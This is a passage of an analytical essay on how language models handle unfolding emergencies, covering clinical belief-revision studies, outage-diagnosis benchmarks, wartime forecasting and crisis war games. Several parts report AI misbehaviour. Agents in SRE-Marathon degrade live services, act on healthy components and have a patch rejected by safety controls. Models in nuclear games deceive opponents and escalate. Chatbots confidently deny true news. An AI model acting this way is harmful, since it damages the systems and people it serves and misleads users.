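The reasons helped the models a lot without adding any new clinical facts, so Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to organise and update their beliefs. This would fit the argument well, because later accounts leave out things like a doctor's reason for discounting a racing heart.

However, the reasons may also have revealed answers. One of the paper's examples explains that an embolism does not usually make the abdomen tender, "making it the least likely diagnosis". A model that reads this no longer has to rank that diagnosis itself. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may have worked partly by pointing to the most relevant diagnosis. A fairer experiment would have removed all statements about how likely each diagnosis was and kept only the medical explanation.

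The models' agreement with the physicians is best judged against the physicians' agreement with each other, which was modest. The two physicians gave a finding exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.766, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best unaided model, GPT-5.2, had a lower correlation of 0.634 with the physicians' consensus. With all the reasons, its correlation rose to 0.842.

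The real gap is probably somewhat larger than those figures imply, because the model's ranking was compared with a settled consensus, which should be less erratic than one physician's opinion. For the individual revisions, the models' kappas ranged from 0.54 to 0.69, but there is no kappa for the two physicians, so it is impossible to tell how far short the models fell.

### Does it help to get the evidence in steps?

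Seven of the eight models did better when the findings came in steps than when they were given the finished story. The exception was Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. If models had learned mainly from finished stories, one might expect them to do best when given one.

The two conditions also differed in how much the models had to write. When they got all the findings at once, the prompt limited their reply to the name of a diagnosis. In the stepwise version, they wrote a short rationale and a new ranking after every finding. The extra writing may have helped more than the order of the evidence did, especially for models that were not already reasoning at length.

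Xiao and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that models do significantly worse on the same cases when information is incomplete. This doesn't really contradict ER-Reason, because in those studies the model had to question a simulated patient and request tests, and it could fail to ask for something important. In ER-Reason the model received every finding without asking, and had all of them by the last step. ER-Reason therefore tests how well a model revises a belief, but not how well it chooses what to find out next, which the model in Ling's experiment had so much trouble doing.

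The same paper reports that accuracy fell as the findings accumulated, and attributes the drop to early mistakes carrying over into later rankings. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 73.7% of cases after one finding and in 69.2% after five. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 71.1% to 55.1%.

Part of that decline comes from a change in the cases, because only 78 of the 194 had a fifth finding, and these had the most diagnoses to choose from. The first three steps give a fairer comparison because they cover the same patients, except for one. Over those steps, GPT-5.2 Thinking fell by 3.2 points and Gemini by 8.9, while o4-mini hardly changed. So there seems to be a real decline, but it is small in the stronger models.

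### Too much revision or too little?

An earlier study by McCoy and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025, provides the best support for the idea that models overreact to weak evidence. The study's first version tested four leading models on 750 script concordance questions from ten medical datasets. Pittman explains in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents and experienced physicians.

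According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the models chose the ends of the scale too often and gave weight to new findings that should have changed nothing. Models tuned for reasoning chose extreme answers especially often. Some medical educators have criticised script concordance tests because candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the extremes. That flaw would make the penalty for extreme answers too large, but treating an irrelevant finding as important is a mistake however the test is scored.

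The models tested in ER-Reason differed widely in how often a finding changed their assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking changed its assessment on 737 of the 787 findings, GPT-5.2 Thinking on 323 and Gemini on 318. The companies that developed these models probably train on much of the same public text, so that text alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its assessment of 418 findings without extended reasoning and 737 with it. Both runs used the same version of the model, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran it. With extended reasoning, Claude's rankings got slightly worse, and GPT-5.2's showed no significant change.

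Rao and colleagues got a somewhat different result in a 2026 study that used written cases with fixed answers, where reasoning models had a significant advantage. But M3 Global Research, a medical survey company, reports that the models in that study tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible.

### Severe cases, mild cases and false alarms

Mehandru and colleagues also compared severe cases with mild ones. The severe group contained 2,258 patients who were admitted to the hospital and whom triage staff had rated urgent or moderately urgent. The mild group contained 1,027 patients who were sent home and had been rated moderately urgent or less urgent. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% on the severe group and 37.0% on the mild one. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored highest on the mild group, at 51.7%.

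One possible explanation is that severe illness is over-represented in writing about medicine, just as real leaks are over-represented in published accounts of alarms. Nobody has tested this. Mehandru and colleagues mention a different explanation, "worst-first" reasoning, in which a doctor rules out whatever could kill the patient before considering milder causes. Emergency doctors deliberately work this way, and a model could have learned it from a guideline as easily as from a collection of dramatic cases.

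The score is also hard to interpret. Everyone in the severe group was admitted and everyone in the mild group went home, so a model that recommended admitting every patient would score very well on the severe group and very badly on the mild one. According to the paper, a patient counts as correct only if the model got both the diagnosis and the admission decision right. But 87.4% of the severe group is about 1,970 patients, and GPT-5.2 identified the right category of disease for only about 1,720 patients in the whole dataset. The comparison must have used a looser standard for the diagnosis.

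This comparison leaves out 434 patients in the dataset whom triage staff rated as urgent but doctors later sent home. The analysis excluded them because their urgency and outcome didn't match, but they are the most useful patients for the argument because they are the closest thing in the data to false alarms. Anyone with access to the notes could check whether the models would have admitted them.

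#### The dispute about ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) found the opposite error in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public. As Mehandru and colleagues summarise it, the service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It told people with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, when they should have gone to an emergency room.

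Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera replied in a paper whose title attributes the failure to "evaluation format, not model capability". They argue that the study posed its cases like exam questions, which is not how people talk to a health chatbot. This matters because a service that can ask about breathing or blood sugar might reach a different conclusion from one that has to answer immediately. But their objection is to what the study measured, and it doesn't establish that the service is safe in ordinary conversations.

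The findings on both sides of the dispute are hard to explain by training text alone. If models recommended urgent care because they had read too much about disasters, they should do so in most settings. But a conference abstract, *The Role of Large Language Models in Emergency Care*, also found under-triage in every model it tested except Claude 3.5. Since the direction of the error changes from one study to the next, the wording of the task and the product's later training probably matter a great deal.

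### Comparisons with doctors

The strongest evidence that models can handle an unfinished case comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, who published in *Science* in 2026. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports five experiments with written cases and a study of randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency room. In one of the written experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its suggestions for 78.3% of published case conferences. It succeeded on 79.8% of cases from before its knowledge cutoff and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be chance, so memory of the published answers can't explain most of the result.

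The study of real patients is more relevant. A model and experienced physicians gave second opinions at three points: triage, the first examination by a doctor, and admission to the hospital. Other physicians graded the opinions without knowing which came from the model. At triage, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of the 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available.

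The argument implies the reverse, because a model that had learned only from accounts written afterwards should struggle most at the beginning. The lead amounts to 9 to 13 patients at one hospital, so its size is uncertain. But even a tie at triage would weaken the claim that models can't reason from incomplete information.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, raised the main objection in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model produced a list of possible diagnoses as a second opinion, but did not make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Someone had already examined the patient, chosen what to measure and written it down. The physicians in the comparison also worked without seeing the patient, so they lacked an advantage they would normally have.

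*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026), by researchers at the Wharton School, partly addresses this with a simulation. A model acted as the doctor in four emergencies, interpreting text, sound and images as the patient's condition changed. It stabilised the patients, and its actions mostly resembled those of an expert emergency physician. It also did at least as well as medical students, who had completed more than 14,000 runs, on case completion, speed and diagnostic accuracy. This is much closer to deciding during an emergency than a written second opinion is. Still, four scenarios are very few, and a teaching simulation probably contains fewer patients with nothing seriously wrong than a real waiting room.

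Access to a good model doesn't necessarily make doctors better at diagnosis, either. In a 2024 randomised trial, physicians who could use GPT-4 did not score significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with only their usual resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Medicine may also be an unusually easy field for a model that learns from public text. Triage protocols and treatment guidelines, many of them free to read, cover what doctors should do while the diagnosis is still uncertain, including which test to order next and when to wait. Retrospective accounts of crises tend to omit these details. There is far less public guidance of this kind about wars or bank failures, so success in an emergency room may not carry over to them.

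### Why these tests can't identify the cause

None of these studies deliberately varied a model's training data. They compared finished models that differed in size, training text, later training and how researchers prompted them. Any of these differences could explain why a model was good or bad at revising its beliefs.

The results also date quickly. The newest model in the main ER-Reason results is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Brodeur and colleagues' written cases used o1-preview, which was already out of date when the paper appeared. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, but nobody seems to have published ER-Reason's belief-revision scores for them. Molina and colleagues list five later publications that cite the dataset. In one of these, by Feng and colleagues, teams of models improved on curated cases but underperformed at matching the labels doctors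 gave in emergencies, according to the title. This contrast is expected if the argument is right, although curated cases are also easier for other reasons, such as cleaner text and more certain diagnoses.

Medicine would be a practical field for comparing two models that differ only in their training text. Researchers could train one copy of an openly available model further on published case reports and another on an equal amount of emergency notes, with each note cut off at the moment of a decision. Both copies would then take the script concordance test on patients who appeared in neither set of training text. If the copy trained on notes revised its judgements better, and especially if it correctly identified more of the urgent-looking patients who could safely go home, the most likely explanation would be the difference in training text. Molina and colleagues list training models on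 sequential notes as one of the intended uses of the dataset, so approved researchers could start with existing notes.

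## Tests on data recorded during computer-system outages

A large online service continuously records data about its own condition, whereas a hospital note contains only what a busy doctor had time to write down. When the service fails, engineers search this telemetry for the cause. Companies seldom publish the telemetry, so outsiders mostly have to rely on reviews written afterwards.

### A review that admits a wrong guess

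Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, published a detailed review of its 18 November 2025 outage the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access rules of a database, which unintentionally made a query return duplicate rows. As a result, a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software grew past a fixed limit. The software crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw error pages.

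The engineers first suspected a massive attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because a new file went out every five minutes, and at first it was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down. Until 13:05 the engineers concentrated on a storage service that the fault had disrupted. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause, and at 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

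This is a good retrospective account that explains the wrong guess and even reproduces messages from the internal chat. But readers learn near the top that there was no attack, and the timeline begins with the database change, which nobody was looking at when the errors started. The review includes a graph of the errors but not the logs and measurements the engineers were searching, so an outsider can't check what other explanations the data might have supported at noon. More open cases are rare, but in 2017 GitLab, a software company, let the public read its engineers' working notes while they tried to recover a deleted database.

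### Half an hour of telemetry

Testing models on the engineers' task requires the telemetry itself. For *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68.5 GB of telemetry. (RCA stands for root cause analysis, which means working out what started a failure.) In one question, the model is told that the market had a failure between 09:00 and 09:30 on 20 March 2022 and must identify which component failed and why. The answer is that one copy of the shipping service was overloaded with disk reads.

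Each question covers a 30-minute window and asks for the component, the reason, the starting time or some combination of these. An answer is correct only if every requested item is right, with the time accurate to within a minute. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, say one window contains about 2 GB of data. That figure can't be typical of the original files, which total 68.5 GB for 298 windows, or at most 0.23 GB per window on average. Either amount is far more than a model can read at once, so it has to search the files with code or work from extracts.

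The collection is also tidier than the failures engineers deal with at work. Three engineers checked 412 failures, and Xu and colleagues removed the 77 in which the telemetry was missing, showed no cause or pointed to a cause other than the recorded one. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes outages in which the evidence was thin or misleading. Xu and colleagues describe the failures as real-world, but Gopal and Krishnan treat those in the market system as deliberately injected, and in the half they audited, the typical gap between faults was under 27 minutes.

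### Scores with and without fault knowledge

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in January 2025, 11.34%, according to the benchmark's website, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025). It used the benchmark's reference agent, which lets a model write and run code on the telemetry. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a third-party tracker page, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The answers have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on some of them.

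*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% for Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with 13.1% and 13.4% for the same models with the reference agent. In the EviRCA system, ordinary software finds the unusual measurements and summarizes them briefly, and the model reasons only about these summaries. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from handling raw data, which has little to do with how people write about crises.

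The remaining errors were mostly errors of judgement. When the models misdiagnosed a failure with a single fault, the software had missed the true component in only 22.5% of cases. In 35%, the model blamed a component that had stronger symptoms but was affected by a fault elsewhere. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 common reasoning failures from tests of six models on OpenRCA and another data set.

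Three groups have measured how much it helps to tell a model what particular faults look like. Gopal and Krishnan report the figures for DeepSeek-V3, which come from a system called RCAFlow, and for GPT-5.2, which come from their own system. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from Wang and colleagues. All are percentages of cases fully solved.

| Model | Knowledge supplied | Bank | Market | Telecom |
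|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No knowledge base | 12.5 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Knowledge base | 40.4 | 34.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | No fault rules | 27.9 | 15.5 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hand-written fault rules | 36.8 | 25.0 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No written guidance | 52.9 | 29.7 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One paragraph of guidance | 52.2 | 29.7 | 62.7 |

Each row can be compared only with the other row for the same model, because the three systems prepare the evidence differently and supply different background information. Each pair also measures the effect of something different. RCAFlow's knowledge base includes diagnostic procedures and instructions for tools as well as descriptions of faults. Most of the hand-written rules for GPT-5.2 came from failures that were also in the test. When Gopal and Krishnan excluded those failures, only the gain on the telecom system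 remained statistically significant.

### Rules learned from earlier failures

Gopal and Krishnan also tested whether a model could learn from old failures with known causes. The market system runs as two separate deployments, here called A and B, with the same design and the same types of fault. The procedure had five steps:

1. Ordinary software compares each measurement with its normal range for that day and keeps the unusual ones.
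2. GPT-5.2 diagnoses 70 failures on deployment A from these extracts.
3. An auditor, also GPT-5.2, receives the correct answer for each failure along with the diagnosing model's reasoning. It reconstructs a chain of evidence leading to the true cause and looks for the point where the diagnosis went wrong.
4. The model turns the audits into general rules. Each rule must cite a specific measurement, log entry or trace, and the system discards any that don't. This produced 429 rules, which the model merged into 158.
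5. GPT-5.2 receives the rules and diagnoses 78 failures on deployment B, which the auditor never examined.

| Rules supplied for deployment B | Cases fully solved | Full score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 78 | 14.10 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 from the names of faults and measurements only | 15 of 78 | 19.23 |
| Hand-written | 19 of 78 | 24.36 |
| Mined from the audits | 28 of 78 | 35.90 |

In one failure on deployment A, the true cause was heavy disk reads in the shipping service. Without rules, the model identified these reads but ruled them out because they began after the trouble in the checkout service. It selected checkout as the cause, although the volume of data read there was about 155 times smaller. With a hand-written rule requiring sustained reads above 100 MB, it compared the two services and chose correctly. The mined rules include a similar test, but it checks for a jump from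 near zero instead of a fixed amount, which may suit a new deployment better.

Hindsight helped here, probably because the procedure tied every rule to the original data. When GPT-5.2 wrote rules from names alone, it could draw only on general knowledge. For 7 of the 15 fault types, the main warning sign in those rules was a measurement that never appeared among the unusual ones. None of the mined rules had this error. A newly hired engineer might make the same mistake, since nobody can learn from public text which measurements are informative in a private system.

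Only the rise from 14.10 to 35.90 is statistically significant. The mined rules' lead over the other two sets could be due to chance, and nearly every score comes from a single run. The mined rules were also based on all 70 failures, while the researchers consulted fewer when they wrote theirs with an AI assistant's help. Nobody has tested the mined rules on a system with a different design.

#### The first anomaly

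According to Gopal and Krishnan, the benchmark's reference agent often didn't examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. They don't report how often this happened. Their own prompt had a related fault, because it told the model to favour the component whose trouble had started earliest. When they deleted that instruction, the model solved 19 cases on deployment B instead of 11, without any mined rules. Its median error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34.

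The researchers suspect that faults came so close together that many windows of data began while effects of the previous fault were still present. Seven of the mined rules are warnings against choosing the earliest anomaly, so part of the benefit of hindsight in this study came from correcting a bad instruction to choose it. When the whole prescribed procedure was removed, the mined rules added 11 solved cases instead of 17.

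Published reviews could encourage the same shortcut of treating the earliest anomaly as the cause, because a review's timeline usually starts with the cause, as Cloudflare's does. But in this experiment the shortcut came from the researchers' prompt, so the result isn't evidence that models learned it from reviews.

#### An auditor who knows the answer

Gopal and Krishnan warn that an auditor who knows the answer can build a chain of evidence that would not stand out from the data alone. The true component had at least one unusual measurement in 69 of the 70 failures, so the auditor almost always had something to cite as evidence. It judged the evidence insufficient for the component in only one case and for the reason in eight.

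Two site reliability engineers, whose job is to keep online services running, reviewed 30 of the auditor's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. But they also knew what had failed, so hindsight could have biased them. The test on deployment B is a better check, because the model had to use the rules without knowing what had failed. Rules based on coincidences would probably not have helped it.

A model can also reach a correct diagnosis through bad reasoning. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that the developers of OpenRCA 2.0 found many correct answers that had no basis in the evidence.

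*Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) tested an agent's ability to diagnose real incidents at a large IT company. Giving the agent the discussions attached to the incident reports did not significantly improve its diagnoses, although such discussions may contain the doubts and discarded ideas that reviews leave out. This is weak evidence against the argument, since the agent used an older model and reading one discussion is very different from training on thousands.

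### Keeping a live system running

OpenRCA tests diagnosis of failures that have already happened. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), by Tian, Bai and colleagues, tests whether agents can keep a system running while it fails. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.) The benchmark runs three demonstration applications with simulated customers. It injects about 60 faults over one hour, with an average of about six active at once, then monitors the applications for another half hour. Some faults are plausible-looking code changes that pass the usual tests.

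Every two minutes the agent gets the full history of alerts and has 110 seconds to investigate, report and act. It can restart a service, return it to an earlier version or repair its code. It gets no notice when a fault starts. For each fault, the agent can earn one point for grouping the alerts into an incident, one for locating the cause and one for repairing it. Each point counts only if the agent has earned the ones before it. The final score is the percentage of available points the agent earns.

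The best of ten methods, which combined a conventional alert-management program with one language-model call per turn, scored 41.3. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and in the main runs only three faults went from correct grouping to repair. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identified the service with a faulty software version but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety controls rejected. It ordered the correct rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

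The low repair rates can't be due to training text alone, because the highest rate among the ten methods, 2.4%, came from Runbook, which uses no language model and has no training text. It follows a fixed table that matches each alert to an action. The other results do seem to fit the argument, which predicts agents that can explain failures but not fix them. As the faults accumulated, a simple agent built on the model Kimi K2.5 made about nine times as many reports per turn but looked things up only about one and a half times as often.

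The time limit probably matters more. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and a repair can take several minutes to deploy. In easier runs, which had five faults that lasted until the end, the simple agent repaired half the faults, although those runs also differed in other ways. Tian and colleagues cite another benchmark, SREGym, on which leading agents dealt with up to 78.5% of incidents presented one at a time. They tested only two inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better under the same pressure.

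Some agents did harm. Compared with doing nothing, one method increased users' failed or slow requests by 50.5% with Kimi K2.5 but reduced them by 6.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each method had only one run per application, so chance may explain part of the difference. Two of the busiest agents with Kimi K2.5 took 46% and 47% of their actions on services that had no active fault of their own.

### What the tests leave out

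OpenRCA specifies which half-hour the model should examine, how many faults it contains, and which components and reasons are possible. The market system has 56 possible components and 15 possible reasons. An engineer on call first has to establish that something is wrong and when it began. The model also gets all the data from the half-hour at once, while an engineer ten minutes into a failure can't see the next twenty. Gopal and Krishnan calculate what is normal from the full day's data, which includes the hours after the failure, and so do Wang and colleagues. An earlier day's data might serve almost as well, but neither group tested that.

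SRE-Marathon removes most of this help, since agents have to notice problems from alerts as they arrive. But faults are frequent in SRE-Marathon, and every OpenRCA window contains at least one. Neither benchmark measures how an agent behaves on an ordinary night, when most alarms don't indicate a real problem. If the argument is right, that is when a model would overreact. Researchers could test this by running SRE-Marathon with few or no faults and counting unnecessary interventions.

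A model's success with outages would also be limited evidence about disasters involving people. Engineers can often test a theory by undoing a recent change and can restore it if they were wrong, but nobody can undo an evacuation or a missile launch. Researchers can inject the same software fault many times, while most wars and epidemics happen once. Outages can still endanger people, for example by cutting off emergency calls, but telemetry would show the failed calls and not what happened to the callers. Telemetry also doesn't capture what people believe or intend, which may be the most important facts in a disaster, as with the Vincennes.

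## Models in a war still under way and in crisis games

Wartime news is full of threats and intentions, which telemetry doesn't record. In their study of the 2026 Middle East conflict, Li and colleagues gave five language models the news in stages, in the order it was published. The models' training had ended before the war began.

### Eleven moments in eight days

American and Israeli forces struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Li and colleagues picked eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, including Iran's first counter-strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the choice of a new Supreme Leader. For each moment, they collected the articles that twelve news outlets had published since 1 February, which came to 158 for the first moment and 1,787 for the last. The models received the newest articles first, up to a limit of 480,000 characters, which probably left room for only about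 300 articles at the last moment.

The models then answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, giving a probability each time. An event counted as having happened if it had done so by the time of writing in mid-March, at least a week after the question's date. With *p* as the model's probability and *y* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

score = 1 − average of |*p* − *y*|

| Theme | Questions | Example | Average score | Range across models |
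|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of war | 13 | Will Iran retaliate? | 0.74 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Spread to other countries | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Economic effects | 9 | Will gas prices rise? | 0.79 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Leaders and signals | 7 | Will Iran's new leaders escalate? | 0.67 | 0.55–0.78 |

The overall average was 0.72, while answering 50% every time would score 0.50. No people answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether 0.72 is good. The formula also rewards overstating confidence. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.58 by answering 70% and 0.70 by answering 100%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which may partly explain why GPT-5.4, which gave cautious probabilities, came last with 0.63.

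They conclude that models are better at following economic cause and effect than at reading ambiguous intentions. But the economic questions may have been easier. For example, it was easy to predict higher gas prices after a major exporter stopped production.

The models scored worst, averaging 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not withdrawn by mid-March, but Gemini's score implies that it had put the chance at 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely, yet its score implies a probability of 66%, which may have included informal steps.

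### One model's view of the war

On 27 February, the day before the strikes, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran. Asked a separate question, it gave a 60% chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. The news included both a huge military build-up and reports of progress at talks in Geneva, and the model seems to have given the talks more weight when the question mentioned diplomacy. It predicted a narrow nuclear agreement through Omani mediators, with tensions easing in one to four weeks.

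A day later it put the chance of Iranian retaliation at 80% and predicted a measured response. It rated a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz as less likely, partly because this would hurt Iran's economy. Within days the strait was effectively closed. In early March, GPT-5.4 wrote that air power might not achieve Washington's widening aims and that a new Iranian leader would need to look strong. By 6 March, it was forecasting a messy, indirect ceasefire followed by a frozen conflict.

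However, the model's estimate of when the fighting would first ease hardly changed. It was one to four weeks at the start, one to three in the middle and two to four at the end. The eleven moments cover only eight days, so this is weak evidence that the model was slow to learn.

Before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick resolution. They mostly treated the build-up as pressure for a deal, and the mediators' reports of progress supported that interpretation. This is some evidence against the idea that learning from accounts of past wars makes models predict the worst, although these five models also rated strikes as likely.

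The early optimism now looks misplaced. According to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, the strait was still blocked in late April, and the White House was examining an Iranian proposal to reopen it. These facts don't show when the heaviest fighting ended, which several of the models had also tried to predict.

None of the models ever predicted a world war, though as the conflict spread they began to describe it as a "globalized regional war", a term that reflected the damage. Li and colleagues asked each question separately, without showing the model its earlier answers, so these shifts were not quite revisions of earlier answers. Each reply was a new assessment based on the latest news.

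They saved all the replies so that others could score them when more was known about how the war had gone. Nobody seems to have published such scores yet.

### How hindsight got into the test

The study includes Claude's full answer, dated 28 February, to the question of whether Iran would retaliate. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance. The answer names Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new Supreme Leader, although the study's own timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. It also mentions Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries, which is the kind of retaliation Claude was supposed to predict.

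Later news had apparently got into the prompt, possibly because news sites had updated some articles and a program that selected articles by their original publication time collected the newer text. The other four models received the same articles, but their published answers still describe the strikes as something that might happen.

Li and colleagues also chose the moments with hindsight. They asked five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, then combined the answers with a review of the news. People are unlikely to remember a day when an attack they feared didn't come. All eleven moments are turning points, so the test can't show how models respond to false alarms, and a model that always predicted escalation would do well on many of the questions.

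*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) does include quiet periods. It tested two older models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, on whether conflicts would escalate, with 30 cases per country. When Llama had to rely on its training, it predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that the study classes as under-covered, such as Burkina Faso and South Sudan, but escalation followed in only 53. GPT-4o also predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Myanmar and was right in three.

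Selection would produce this pattern if people write little about a country except when there is violence. But GPT-4o made the opposite error in four heavily covered countries, where it missed every escalation. Both models may have based their answers on a country's reputation. When GPT-4o also received evidence about Iran, it caught three of the four escalations there instead of none, but it also raised nine false alarms.

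Even with better-chosen moments, the models in the 2026 study would still have given opinions on public news, without operational records or any power to act. They could not ask for missing facts or wait for the next day's news before answering.

### Chatbots that denied the news

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that the magazine Wired asked several AI services about it a little before nine that morning, Eastern time, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Gemini did not deny the capture.

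The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the design of language models. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (2026), he argues that a model is stuck at the time of its training and that everything its developers add afterwards is more or less unreliable. He considers it laughable to plan a war with such systems.

The ChatGPT version that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, but that explains only part of the failure. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was probably in the software that decides when to search. Marcus found the problem apparently fixed within hours. Perplexity's spokesperson told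 Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on it.

These failures are not evidence that retrospective text harms models. A model trained entirely on duty logs and radio transcripts would also have no information about an event after its cutoff, and could deny that it happened if the search failed. The remedy is to give the model current news, as Li and colleagues did. Even then, in the working notes of Qwen, one of their models, the articles are first described as "simulated future news from 2026" and then treated as real.

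The denials' confident tone is a separate fault. During an emergency, a caller who reports something true and is told it is misinformation might stop reporting. A model that can identify its training cutoff should respond that it can't confirm the event, whatever kind of text it was trained on.

### Crisis games with experts and students

In crisis games, researchers can compare the actions models choose with those people choose. An early example, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national-security experts in 21 teams. The players advised an American president on an imagined confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. By the second of the game's two moves, a new AI weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members.

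GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 8. The study had so few human teams that it may have missed differences in some of these actions. GPT-3.5 was also more violent than GPT-4 and more willing to fire at Chinese vessels, so its larger number of matches didn't make it a safer adviser.

The models also had to write each team's discussion. Lamparth and colleagues found that the imagined players hardly disagreed, and that describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The lack of disagreement resembles the missing deliberation in retrospective accounts, but it could also come from developers training chatbots to be agreeable. Both models are long out of date.

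In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on games from American university courses, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. Each group of students played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from menus of three to six options. All the games except the wildfire had a second round.

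In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Someone picking at random from three to six options would agree with the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so the models' second-round agreement was little or no better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the drop to models updating their strategies differently from people as the situation becomes more complex. Their prompt suggests a simpler reason, since they had each model choose for every country in both rounds at once. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the models had no results to respond to. The experiment therefore can't show how models revise a plan after seeing its consequences.

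There is also no measure of how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. A model that disagreed with the students may have made the better choice.

### Nuclear games

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three leading models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises lasting many turns, with 21 match-ups in all. Each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation, forecast what would happen and act. According to Panda and Reddie, one or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of strategic nuclear attack. Solopova and colleagues add that the models sometimes deceived each other by signalling one action and taking another.

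Panda and Reddie praise the design but object to treating the results as evidence about real nuclear crises. A war game with human players is useful because it shows how people reason under pressure, and the players can explain themselves in a discussion afterwards. A game between models provides data only about models. Payne accepts this limit and describes his subject as "machine psychology", but his results would still matter to a government considering a role for a model in nuclear decisions.

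The cause of the escalation is less clear. Panda and Reddie suspect it comes from the published writing on nuclear strategy, which contains little about how to accept defeat. Payne suggests it may come from the training in which people rate a model's answers. If he is right, changing the texts on nuclear strategy that models are trained on might not help much.

The other games also make it hard to attribute the escalation to the texts alone. In Solopova and colleagues' experiment, models trained in some of the same ways most often justified their choices by citing stability and avoiding escalation. That category also included deterrence, so the explanations may sound more peaceful than they were. This difference between games fits League and Dawson's suspicion that a game's rules produce the escalation.

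In all these games, the designers wrote tidy briefings in which nearly every fact had a purpose, and the players knew from the start that they were in a crisis. The experts' game let players order intelligence-gathering, but their choices in the first move didn't change what they learned in the second. Such games can show which options a model chooses once someone has described the problem, but not whether it would recognise the problem among false alarms or how it would decide what to find out.

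### Forecasting tournaments

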